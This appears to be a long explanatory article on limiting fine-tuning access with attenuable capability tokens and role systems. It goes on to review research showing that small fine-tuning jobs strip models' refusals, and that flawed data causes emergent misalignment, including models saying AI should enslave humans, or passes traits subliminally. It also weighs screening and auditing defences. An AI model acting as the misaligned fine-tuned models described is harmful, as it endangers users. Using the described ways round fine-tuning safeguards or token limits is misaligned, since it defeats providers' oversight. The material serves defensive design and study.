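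Holders can reduce the damage further. Before each request, the contractor's software could add caveats to the copy of the token it sends, limiting that copy to one operation and the next thirty seconds. Someone who finds the copy in a log file an hour later can do nothing with it. This doesn't help if a thief breaks into the contractor's computer, where the longer-lived token is stored.

A stronger defence is proof of possession. The hospital adds a caveat naming a public key, and the server then requires each request to be signed with the matching private key. The contractor can keep that key in a security chip that never releases it. The signature must cover the request or a fresh number from the server, or a thief could reuse an old signature with a stolen token. Fly.io gets a similar effect by tying some tokens to one virtual machine, so an attacker must control that machine to use them.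 Neither method stops a contractor from willingly signing requests for another client.

### Taking a token back

Miller and colleagues argue that someone who gives out a capability can arrange in advance to revoke it, contrary to critics who have long said this is impossible. For example, Alice gives Bob a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol, and keeps a switch for it. When she turns the switch off, Bob still has the forwarder, but it no longer passes his messages on. Jerry Leichter, quoted in a 2015 mailing-list reply by Bill Frantz, complained that such answers defend capabilities by adding extensions to them. The complaint has some force for tokens, because revoking one early requires the server to keep a record and check it on each request, much as it would with an access list.

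Fly.io keeps a table of revoked identifiers. A token and all tokens derived from it begin with the same identifier, so one entry revokes them all. Servers that cache the results of earlier checks regularly poll the central service for new revocations. If a server loses contact for too long, it clears its cache, which guards against the stale permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is meant to prevent.

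If the hospital wants to dismiss its contractor, revoking the contractor's token by identifier would also disable the hospital's own token, which has the same identifier. The hospital could instead ask the provider for a separate token for each contractor, or it could use the login caveat and tell its login service to stop issuing discharges to that firm. The second option takes effect when the last discharge expires and doesn't involve the provider. In either case, revocation blocks only new requests, and a training job already running will continue unless someone cancels it.

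### Caveats the server does not recognise

Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat to it, including one the server has no code to test. Axley (2019), in *Mental model for caveats*, a post to a macaroons discussion group, asked how a server could be ready for conditions that any intermediary might write. A server can't prepare for all of them, so it has to refuse a request if the macaroon carries a caveat it can't test. Hilton, in *It would be nice if the first-party caveats added to discharge macaroons*, a bug report about a login service run by the software company Canonical, explains that an unfamiliar caveat may express a restriction that the request violates. If the hospital adds "dataset = notes-2026" and the server skips it, the contractor can train on any data, and the hospital has no warning that its limit failed.

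The provider therefore needs to publish a fixed list of caveats and their exact meanings. Fly.io wrote its own macaroon software partly because the existing open-source version treats caveats as free text. A fixed list stops the hospital from inventing conditions, but the hospital can still enforce some of its own through a third-party caveat. If the provider has no caveat for "only on weekdays", the hospital's login service can refuse to issue discharge tokens at weekends.

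New operations create the opposite danger, because an old token may permit an operation its issuer never considered. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete command. Its existing tokens don't restrict operations, because reading was the only one available, so a server that only checks caveats would let their holders delete files. They recommend refusing the new operation to old tokens, or writing the service's version into each token. Caveats that list what is allowed are safer here than caveats that list what is forbidden. The samples in *Fly.io Token Attenuation Examples* list what is allowed; one permits only reading two named applications, and another permits only a single named operation.

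### Would ordinary roles do as well?

Many platforms, including Microsoft's, already limit access by role. A provider could create an account for the contractor, give it a role that covers one checkpoint, and set an end date. The server would enforce the same three limits as in the macaroon example. The hospital could also see on one screen who has access to what, whereas the provider has no record of a token that someone narrows on their own computer until someone uses it.

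Roles become awkward when customers want divisions that the provider didn't foresee. Ptacek wanted Fly.io's customers to invent their own roles without asking the company, and caveats allow that. Caveats also let the hospital's contractor narrow its token again for a subcontractor, without a new account or an administrator's help.

Few customers seem to want this. After a couple of years of running what it believes is the internet's largest macaroon system, Fly.io reported that its users "don't really take advantage of token features". The company uses those features heavily to ensure that each of its servers can reach only the secrets of the customers whose programs that server runs. The system took over two years to launch, and Ptacek admits that caveats, which can only restrict, are an awkward way to express some roles. Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

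A provider can limit the hospital itself as effectively with a role or a rule on the server as with a token, and can change the role or rule without revoking anything. Tokens are more useful when the hospital passes part of its access to a contractor, or when the provider's own training machines act for many customers and each machine should receive only the access its current job needs.

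## Which fine-tuning limits can a token express?

A token can express any condition that the server can check when a request arrives. That includes most limits on where training starts, how much the customer trains and what happens to the result. For some limits, the server only needs to compare a value, such as the date or an adapter's rank, with the one allowed. Others require the server to keep records, such as how much the customer has already trained or which run produced a checkpoint.

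### An illustrative token

The hypothetical token below is a macaroon that a provider issues to a reseller, a company that buys fine-tuning in bulk and sells it to hospitals. Its budget counts "text tokens", the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which engineers also call "tokens".

```
id        = reseller-0417
base      in {base-large, base-small}
ops       in {train, save, sample, deploy}
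rank      <= 32
budget    reseller <= 1,000 million text tokens
loss      in {cross_entropy, importance_sampling, ppo}
time      < 2028-01-01
export    = no
serve_in  = accounts of the reseller's clients
signature = ...
```

"Sample" means getting test outputs from a model, and "deploy" means putting it into regular use. Each caveat needs its own check:

| Caveat | What the server checks | When |
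|---|---|---|
| Base model | The base model is on the list. If training starts from a checkpoint, the server reads the base model from the checkpoint's record. | When it creates a run |
| Operations | The requested operation is on the list. | On every request |
| Adapter rank | The rank is a whole number from 1 to 32, in the request or in the checkpoint's record. | When it creates a run |
| Budget | The counter has enough left for the requested work. | Before each step or, for a managed job, before the job starts |
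| Loss functions | The loss function is on the list. | Before each step or, for a managed job, before the job starts |
| Expiry | The server's clock shows an earlier time. | On every request, and during long jobs |
| Export | The request would not send weights out of the service. | On every download, and on every copy to another account |
| Serving | The account using the tuned model is on the list. | At deployment, and on every request to the model |

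How well the expiry date works depends on who runs the training loop. If the customer runs it, each step is a new request, so training stops at the deadline. In a managed job, the provider runs the loop, and a single request can start hours of training. If the provider checks the date only at the start, a customer who submits a two-day job a minute before the deadline gets almost two extra days. The provider could check again during the job, or refuse jobs that wouldn't finish in time.

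The loss caveat is easy to check but restricts less than it seems to. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* lists Tinker's loss functions as cross-entropy, importance sampling, PPO, CISPO, DRO and custom. Cross-entropy trains a model to imitate examples, while importance sampling and PPO are used for reinforcement learning. A hospital might allow only cross-entropy so that a contractor trains on doctors' notes and not on a grader's scores. But the contractor could generate many drafts, score them with a private grader, and train on the best ones with cross-entropy. This would be a simple form of reinforcement learning, yet each request would name a permitted loss. A caveat that allows "custom" permits any loss the service can compute.

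The server could not check a caveat such as "the model must still refuse to help make a nerve agent" because there would be nothing to look up. The closest a token can come is to require that a checkpoint pass a named evaluation before anyone deploys it, much like Microsoft's rule for checkpoints from paused jobs.

### From the provider to the contractor

The hospital buys its fine-tuning from the reseller, then hires a contractor to improve its discharge-note model. The reseller and the hospital each add caveats before passing the token on:

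| | Provider to reseller | Reseller to hospital | Hospital to contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | base-large or base-small | base-large | checkpoint notes-v3 |
| Operations | train, save, sample, deploy | train, save, sample, deploy | train, save, sample |
| Maximum rank | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Budget in text tokens | 1 billion | 200 million | 20 million |
| Loss functions | cross-entropy, importance sampling, PPO | cross-entropy, PPO | cross-entropy |
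| Valid until | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Export | no | no | no |
| Serving | the reseller's clients | the hospital | the hospital, but the contractor can't deploy |

The contractor's token contains 19 caveats: eight from the provider, six from the reseller and five from the hospital. It includes three expiry dates and three budgets, and the server tests all of them.

The contractor has 1,000 examples, each about 4,000 text tokens long. Four passes through them use 16 million text tokens and leave 4 million for test drafts. Seven passes would need 28 million, so the server would refuse the request, even though the hospital's own budget could cover it.

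The starting-point caveat should permit training from notes-v3 and from any checkpoint that descends from it. If it permits only notes-v3, a contractor whose program crashes on the second day can't resume from the checkpoint saved on the first. The server can check descent only if it records which checkpoint each run started from.

### Budgets need a counter

Checking a rank caveat gives the same result however many times the contractor presents the token, but the result for a budget caveat depends on how much the contractor has already used. The token can't store that amount, because the contractor could keep a copy from before the first job and present it again.

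*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a standard for tokens that AI agents pass to one another. The tokens restrict which tools an agent may call and with what values, but not how many times. Niyikiza leaves that to other controls, such as rate limits. A fine-tuning provider can count uses on the server that checks its tokens.

The server has to check the balance and subtract the full amount requested in one indivisible step before work starts. Otherwise, if the balance is 4 million text tokens, the contractor could copy the token to ten machines and send ten simultaneous requests for 3 million each. If the server checks the balance for all ten before subtracting anything, it accepts them all and the contractor trains on 30 million. If a job fails halfway, the server can return the unused part to the balance.

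Each request by the contractor draws on three counters. The 16 million text tokens of training come off all three, leaving the contractor with 4 million and the hospital with 184 million, and reducing the reseller's billion by the same amount. These shared counters matter because the cryptography doesn't stop a reseller from promising more than it has. If it gives eight hospitals 200 million each, it has promised 1.6 billion, and all eight tokens have valid signatures. The server stops at a billion, which protects the provider, but a hospital that trains late in the year may find that the others have used up the reseller's budget.

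The hospital writes the contractor's budget caveat on its own computer, so the server has no record of that budget until a request arrives and must create the counter then. It can label the counter with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token's contents up to and including that caveat, so that all copies of the token share one counter. The contractor gains nothing by adding a budget under a new name, because the old caveat is still in the token. Two contractors whose tokens have identical text would also share a counter, so the hospital should put each contractor's name in the caveat.

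A provider with data centres in several regions must either have them share the counter, which slows each request a little, or divide the balance among them. If each of four regions holds 5 million text tokens, each can check jobs against its own balance, but one region might reject a 6-million-token job while the other three still have plenty left.

### Checkpoints have to inherit limits

Limits in a token apply to requests that carry the token, but a checkpoint can outlast the token used to create it. The hospital may also hold more than one token. Suppose it has a clinical contract that allows 200 million text tokens of training but forbids export, and a research contract that allows only 5 million but permits export, because the provider is willing to let models from small experiments leave its servers but not heavily trained ones.

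The hospital trains on 200 million text tokens under the clinical token and saves a checkpoint. It then loads that checkpoint under the research token, trains for one step and saves again. If the server checks only the token that made the latest checkpoint, it treats the model as exportable and trained for only one step. The hospital can therefore export a heavily trained model without forging anything or exceeding either budget.

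To prevent this, the server has to record limits with the checkpoint. Let *L*(*c*) be the set of uses that checkpoint *c*'s record permits, and let *P*(*T*) be the set that token *T* permits for checkpoints made with it. When a run starts from a checkpoint, the server gives the new one

*L*(new) = *L*(parent) ∩ *P*(*T*)

and it accepts a later request only if both the token presented and the checkpoint's record permit it. *L*(new) can't be larger than *L*(parent), so no number of extra steps can widen what the hospital may do with the model. If the service lets customers merge several checkpoints, the result needs the intersection of all their limits.

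Only some caveats should pass to the checkpoint. The contractor's access ends on 1 March, but the hospital will want to use the improved model in April, so the expiry date should restrict only the token. The budget should also restrict only the token. Export and serving limits concern the trained weights, so they should pass to the checkpoint.

The server also needs a rule for who may lift an inherited limit. A hospital that restricts its contractor's work to a test account will want to move the model to its live system after testing. The server can safely allow this when the hospital presents its own token, because the hospital could have done the same training without the test-account caveat. The contractor's token begins with the same chain of caveats as the hospital's, so the server can determine that the hospital, or someone it delegated to, added that limit. The hospital can't lift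 the provider's ban on export, because it couldn't have done the training without that ban.

The record has to survive copying, but it doesn't cover text that the model writes. The hospital could generate thousands of notes with the restricted model and use them to train another one, and the new model's record would show no connection to the restricted model.

### Whose rights a training job uses

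A training job usually needs to read a dataset and write checkpoints, and a reinforcement fine-tuning job also needs to call a grader. If the provider's machines use their own access to open whatever files the customer names, they become confused deputies, like Tymshare's compiler. A contractor could name another hospital's patient records as the training file and then recover details from the fine-tuned model.

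AWS avoids this by running the job under a role that belongs to the customer. According to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, the customer creates a service role, a set of permissions that Amazon Bedrock can take on while it runs the job. The customer gives the role access to the training and validation data and to the job's output location. The job can then read the hospital's files only where the hospital has allowed it.

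The hospital still has to control who can start jobs with that role. Otherwise, a contractor whose own account can't open patient records might use the role to start a job that trains a model on those records. AWS has a separate permission, PassRole, that controls which roles a user may pass to a service.

With capability tokens, the service could derive a narrower token from the contractor's token for each job. The new token would permit reading a single dataset, writing one new checkpoint and calling one grader, for twelve hours. The service would give the training machine only that token, so a bug or a break-in on the machine would expose one job's data rather than everything the contractor can reach.

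If the grader is another hosted model, the provider should check that the customer's token permits its use and count the grader's text tokens against the budget. If the grader is a program at a web address the customer supplies, the customer might enter an address inside the provider's network that the training machine can reach but outsiders can't. The provider should call graders from a machine that has no access to internal systems. The provider also shouldn't send the customer's token with the drafts, because whoever runs the grader could use it.

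### What Tinker, OpenAI and AWS use

No fine-tuning service seems to use attenuable tokens, whose permissions the holder can reduce. Tinker, OpenAI and AWS all control fine-tuning through roles and the permissions attached to them.

Tinker divides a customer's organisation into projects. Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions* describes three roles within a project:

- A Project Manager can do everything, including deleting data and adding people.
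- A Project Member can train, save checkpoints and copy them to other projects.
- A Project Sampler can only run finished models, and can't see the training runs or use a checkpoint to start a new one.

The Sampler role relies on a distinction between two kinds of checkpoint. One holds only the weights and can produce outputs. The other also holds the optimiser's state and is the only kind that can start or resume training.

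The hospital can't share a single checkpoint on Tinker, because sharing applies to whole projects. To limit its contractor to notes-v3, it would create a new project, copy notes-v3 into it and make the contractor a Member there. That restricts the starting checkpoint fairly well, but roles have no settings for rank, loss function, budget or end date. The contractor could train with any loss Tinker supports, and someone at the hospital would have to remember to remove the contractor on 1 March.

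The default settings leave other gaps. The contractor has to join the hospital's organisation to use the new project. Every organisation has a Default project, where all members can initially read and write everything. Tinker puts work there whenever an engineer doesn't name a project, so the contractor could see any discharge-note models stored there. Making the Default project read-only would stop new work there, but the contractor could still read the existing work.

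Ordinary members can also create projects unless an administrator turns this off. The contractor could create one and copy notes-v3 into it. Tinker keeps no link between a copy and the original, so the contractor could still reach the copy after being removed from the hospital's project. The hospital would have to find the new project too, or remove the contractor from the organisation. A Tinker checkpoint inherits its project from the session that produced it, but this determines who can see the checkpoint, and the copy would belong to a different project.

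OpenAI lets customers build custom roles from permissions. One permission covers creating and retrieving fine-tuning jobs, and a role can grant it for reading or writing. The permission has no setting to limit the base model or the size of the job. OpenAI advises customers to put contractors in a group with no organisation-wide role and add them only to particular projects. Role changes can take up to 30 minutes to take effect, so a dismissed contractor may still be able to start a job during that time.

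When a user has several roles, Tinker applies the most permissive one and OpenAI grants the union of them all. Either way, the user can make any request that at least one role permits, so an administrator who adds the contractor to a team for convenience may widen the contractor's access without noticing. By contrast, a request must satisfy every caveat on a token, so adding a caveat never gives the holder more access.

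OpenAI's project keys can narrow a user's access once. A request succeeds only if both the key and the user's role in the project allow it, so an engineer could give a monitoring script a key that can read fine-tuning jobs but not create them. However, the script can't narrow the key further for another program, and the key can't set a rank limit or a budget.

OpenAI lets a customer share a single checkpoint, which Tinker doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Checkpoints*, an organisation's owner uses an administrator's key to give chosen projects in the same organisation access to a tuned checkpoint. The permission records the project and when the permission was created. It has no field for allowed operations or an expiry date, so the owner has to delete the permission to end the sharing.

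AWS gives customers more ways to write conditions, because its permission system covers many products besides fine-tuning. The hospital can encrypt its custom model with a key it manages, then use the key's policy to decide which roles may run the model. This resembles a serving caveat, but the hospital sets it and can change it, so it doesn't protect AWS from the hospital. AWS stores the custom model in a bucket that AWS controls. AWS can also issue temporary credentials with fewer permissions than the role they come from, but the customer must request each one from AWS.

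Administrators on Tinker and OpenAI can also review past activity. Thinking Machines has an interface for reading its audit log, and OpenAI's *Audit Logs* includes an entry whenever someone creates or deletes a checkpoint permission. A hospital could use these records to discover that a contractor's access was too broad, though perhaps only after the contractor had used it.

A provider could add a maximum rank, a list of allowed losses, a budget and an end date as settings on a role. It would still need counters to track usage against the budget, and it would still need to make checkpoints inherit the limits.

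### Proposals for AI agents

Most recent proposals for attenuable tokens concern AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by calling other software. Within seconds, an agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which may hand part of that to a third. Each agent usually needs only part of the user's access. Agents could also do fine-tuning, since Thinking Machines has written its Tinker training recipes for coding agents as well as people. A hospital might give such an agent a token that allows one training run of 2 million text tokens and expires after six hours.

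Tomašev and colleagues (2026) proposed Delegation Capability Tokens, based on macaroons or Biscuits, in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*. In their example, an agent gets read-only access to one project's folder in a company's Google Drive. They also suggested rules about which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent can be good at its own task but bad at judging which other agents to trust. They only outlined the tokens and presented no working system.

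The first block of a token in *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) sets the permitted actions, a spending ceiling in dollars, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes the token on adds a signed block with narrower permissions. Each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token takes less than a millisecond even after five handovers. Both would be negligible for a training job. In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attacks, which were of six kinds. If the holder can copy the token, enforcing its dollar ceiling still requires a counter to track spending, and AIP doesn't require agents to add the blocks that report what a task cost.

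Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards and has not yet endorsed the draft. Suppose a contractor has tokens from hospitals A and B for the same operations, and derives a narrower token from A's for a subcontractor. In a careless design, the subcontractor could present that token with B's chain and charge the training to B. The draft prevents this by requiring each derived token to contain a hash of its parent. The chained signatures in macaroons also prevent it.

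The proposals differ more on revocation. Agents may work across many companies' systems, so designers want any of those systems to be able to check a token without calling its issuer. But a system that checks tokens this way can't detect that the issuer has revoked one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) listed offline revocation as an open problem, and Niyikiza leaves it out of the draft, recommending short lifetimes instead. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests either lifetimes of about five minutes or checking every parent in the chain, which takes longer as the chain grows. *AGENTCAP* (2026) is stricter and rechecks each handover for revocation every time instead of relying on earlier results.

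A fine-tuning provider has an easier problem because every request already comes to its own server, so the provider can check the whole chain at the start of a job and again at each checkpoint.

The agent proposals broadly agree that each handover should narrow the rights it passes on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this a shared intuition among a few early sources, not a settled consensus. According to the survey, it is still unclear how to describe a task precisely enough for a machine to enforce and clearly enough for users to understand. The hospital has the same difficulty. It wants to limit its contractor to "make the discharge notes better and change nothing else", but its token can specify only notes-v3, rank 16, cross-entropy and 20 million text tokens.

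## Does limiting the training job limit what the model learns?

The contractor's token permits 20 million text tokens of training on notes-v3, at rank 16, with cross-entropy loss. These caveats limit the job, but the provider can infer little from them about the resulting model. In one experiment, less than twenty cents' worth of training removed most of a model's refusals. In others, data that looked harmless changed models in ways that nobody would have guessed from reading the data.

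### Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden change

A caveat tests a single request, but a behaviour limit concerns the weights that result from many requests. Training gets from one to the other by repeating a simple rule:

```
new weights = old weights - step size × gradient
```

The gradient contains one number for each trainable weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If *w0* is the starting weights and *g1*, *g2* and so on are the gradients at each step, the weights after *T* steps are:

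```
wT = w0 - step size × (g1 + g2 + ... + gT)
```

Suppose a score measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing a particular dangerous request, and the model refuses whenever the score is above 0. The score starts at 2 and each training step lowers it by 0.01, so the model still refuses after 150 steps but complies after 250. At ten examples per step, the contractor's four passes through 1,000 examples take 400 steps. Every step satisfies the same caveats, and the step at which the model switches from refusing to complying is no bigger than the rest.

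The provider could measure the score for one wording of the request, but there are countless other wordings and other dangerous requests, each with its own score. The training doesn't protect any of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

```
loss = - sum over the customer's examples of log p(answer | prompt)
```

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the customer's answer. The sum covers only the customer's examples, so nothing in it penalises the model for ceasing to refuse something else. All prompts run through the same weights, and a change that improves discharge notes can also alter the reply to a question about nerve agents.

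In a managed job, the provider computes every gradient and stores every weight. But nobody can reliably tell what a model will do by inspecting its billions of weights, so the provider has no list of acceptable weights to check the result against. It can change the update rule to help preserve safety, but that is a different kind of limit from a cap on the job.

### How little training removes refusals

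Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect on two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service, where the only setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the replies. The figures below are the percentage of replies given the worst grade.

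| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, written to make the model obedient | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. For the second row, Qi and colleagues varied the number of training passes, and the table gives the highest rate for each model.

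The harmless datasets did less damage than the deliberate attacks, but they matter to a provider because most customers are honest. A hospital's model could lose part of its safety training even if no one did anything wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training while learning something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

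Ten examples can't teach a model much about weapons or malware. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, the training seems to remove guardrails broadly and expose behaviour the model already had, which would explain why ten examples were enough. Teaching a skill the base model lacks should take more data, so a cap on training may do more to stop a model from getting better at hacking than to keep it refusing harmful requests.

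The problem continued after those two models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to reproduce eight published attacks on GPT models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and all eight got past the existing checks.

### Would tighter caps help?

To stop Qi and colleagues' attack by capping the number of training examples, a provider would have to set the cap below ten. Microsoft's service already requires at least ten examples per job, and OpenAI's did too, according to a customer's forum post, *Gpt-4o-mini fine-tuning with only 10 lines of code*. The smallest job these services accept is therefore large enough for the attack, and useful jobs are usually far larger.

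A cap on steps has the same trouble. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five steps, and the contractor's legitimate job takes 400.

The attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20, so a spending cap low enough to block it would block almost every real job too. The contractor's budget of 20 million text tokens is also too large to block the attack. If the ten examples were 500 tokens each, five passes through them would use 25,000 tokens, or 0.125% of that budget.

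Limits on other settings may help honest customers. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca, the model generally lost more of its safety training with a larger step size and fewer examples per step. A provider can check both settings exactly, and keeping each within a sensible range would prevent some of these accidental losses. It wouldn't stop the deliberate attack, which worked on GPT-3.5 even though OpenAI chose every setting except the number of passes through the data.

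### Bad answers in one subject can spread to others

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can give a model bad behaviour that has no obvious connection to the data. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AI should enslave humans and suggested poisoning a husband. It gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

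The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two controls. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers after the researchers rewrote the requests so that users openly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Because the second control used the same answers as the harmful dataset, a provider's filter that examined only the answers could not have told the two datasets apart.

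Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect outside programming in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while correct answers caused none. The subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a reviewer to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice also caused misalignment in a different OpenAI model, so a customer who supplies only the grader can produce the effect.

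Their explanation is that the original training teaches a model many characters, some of them villains. Becoming more like a villain is one way to get better at predicting bad advice, and a villain behaves badly on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives further evidence for this and reports that even the first training step is measurably linked to broad misalignment. If so, stopping a job early would reduce the effect, but a cap on steps couldn't stop the job before the effect begins.

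No single threshold for the amount of bad data fits all of the results here. Training on 500 different examples of Betley and colleagues' code had little effect, while training on 6,000 had a strong one. A cap on examples would have helped in that case, but it would also have blocked many useful jobs. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increases the effect.

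The adapter's size is no better a guide to what the model learns. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough. The hospital's cap of rank 16 is far higher.

An ordinary hospital with a few errors in its notes is probably at little risk, because the experiments mostly used artificial data in which a large share of the answers were wrong in the same way. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from the same documents did. The effect is also easy to reverse once someone notices it. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure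 code.

A provider that relies on a single misalignment score may miss the behaviour it cares about. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Twelve of the datasets had a matching control with good answers to the same prompts, and training on these controls produced almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall score could differ greatly in which behaviours had got worse.

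Testing a fine-tuned model only on the topic it was trained on may miss misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with the same kind of task than to prompts on the same topic. For a model that turns records into discharge notes, this suggests testing how it summarises financial or legal documents as well as how it answers medical questions.

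### Traits can pass through data that doesn't mention them

A reviewer who knew enough medicine could at least find the wrong health advice, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data contains nothing for a reviewer to find.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models. It has four steps:

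1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves an animal such as wolves, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 replies to each.

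In one set-up, the share of replies naming a wolf rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student model in the same way, through numbers, code or worked reasoning.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight further tasks, with control students whose teachers had neutral instructions. In every task, some but not all traits passed from teacher to student. In the summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. Both datasets came from the same task, so a limit on the kind of data would either allow both or block both.

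A rank cap can even be counterproductive. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises with adapter rank and then falls. In another of their wolf experiments, the share was 97.9 per cent at rank 8 and 17.9 per cent at rank 256. A provider that capped rank at 16 to limit learning would have allowed the first adapter and refused the second.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions during testing differed from those in training. This is only partly reassuring, because fine-tuning services commonly train adapters and customers often keep the same instructions in training and use. Askin and colleagues found that a teacher's misalignment can transfer even when the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. The student wrote its own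 replies to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each word. This transferred misalignment more effectively than training on the teacher's text.

Subliminal learning is less likely than the others to be used as a deliberate attack on a hosted model. Egler and colleagues point out that it may require a misaligned teacher with the same architecture as the student. It could more easily happen by accident. A hospital might use its old tuned model to draft training examples for the next one. If the old model has picked up a bad trait, the drafts could pass it on, and the provider's checkpoint records wouldn't show the connection.

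### How providers screen training data

Providers commonly run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over the uploaded dataset. If it flags too many examples, the provider refuses the job before training begins. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) describes this as the usual safeguard.

How much data screening catches depends partly on the classifier. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful answers through three moderation tools available in 2023. OpenAI's flagged 21, Google's Perspective 17 and the open-source Detoxify 27. GPT-4, given a written policy to apply, flagged all 100. A provider could do much better by paying for a stronger model to screen the data, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 was.

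Better screening of training data has limits, though. Neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged any of the ten obedience examples, which contained no harmful content. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, benign datasets with nothing to flag, also weakened both models' safety.

Screening also creates problems for honest customers. A person or program has to read the hospital's patient records, which Qi and colleagues note raises privacy concerns. Medical text often mentions overdoses, poisons and self-harm, so a filter strict enough to block harmful training data might also reject a hospital's emergency department notes.

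Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that defences which evaluate training samples or requests one at a time are limited in principle, not only by weak classifiers. They recommended research on defences that evaluate many samples or requests together.

### Judging the data, the model and the account together

Egler and colleagues tested one such defence. They gave an AI agent the training dataset, the model before fine-tuning and the model afterwards, and asked it to investigate and then score the job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent could form a suspicion from the data and test it on the model. They ran it on models from the eight attacks and on five harmless ones. With the alarm threshold set so that 1 per cent of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm, the results were:

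| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| A standard safety benchmark only | 19.4% |
| The training data only | 23.1% |
| The data, both models, a benchmark it could adapt, and other tools | 56.2% |

Combining the evidence more than doubled the detection rate, but over two in five attacks still went undetected. Repeating the audit also helped. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits of the same job detected 49.4 per cent of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single agent using the same tools.

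Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate would flag many honest jobs on a busy service. Suppose customers run 10,000 jobs a month and 20 of them are attacks. The agent would catch about 11 attacks and flag about 100 honest jobs, so roughly nine in ten flagged jobs would be honest. Some of those flags would still be useful. Egler and colleagues found that their agent sometimes gave high scores to jobs with no harmful intent because the training had weakened the model's refusals, so the model may still have broken the behaviour limit.

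Other methods look for signs inside the model. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona". It rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while their ordinary tests still found no misaligned answers. However, they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a provider often won't know this.

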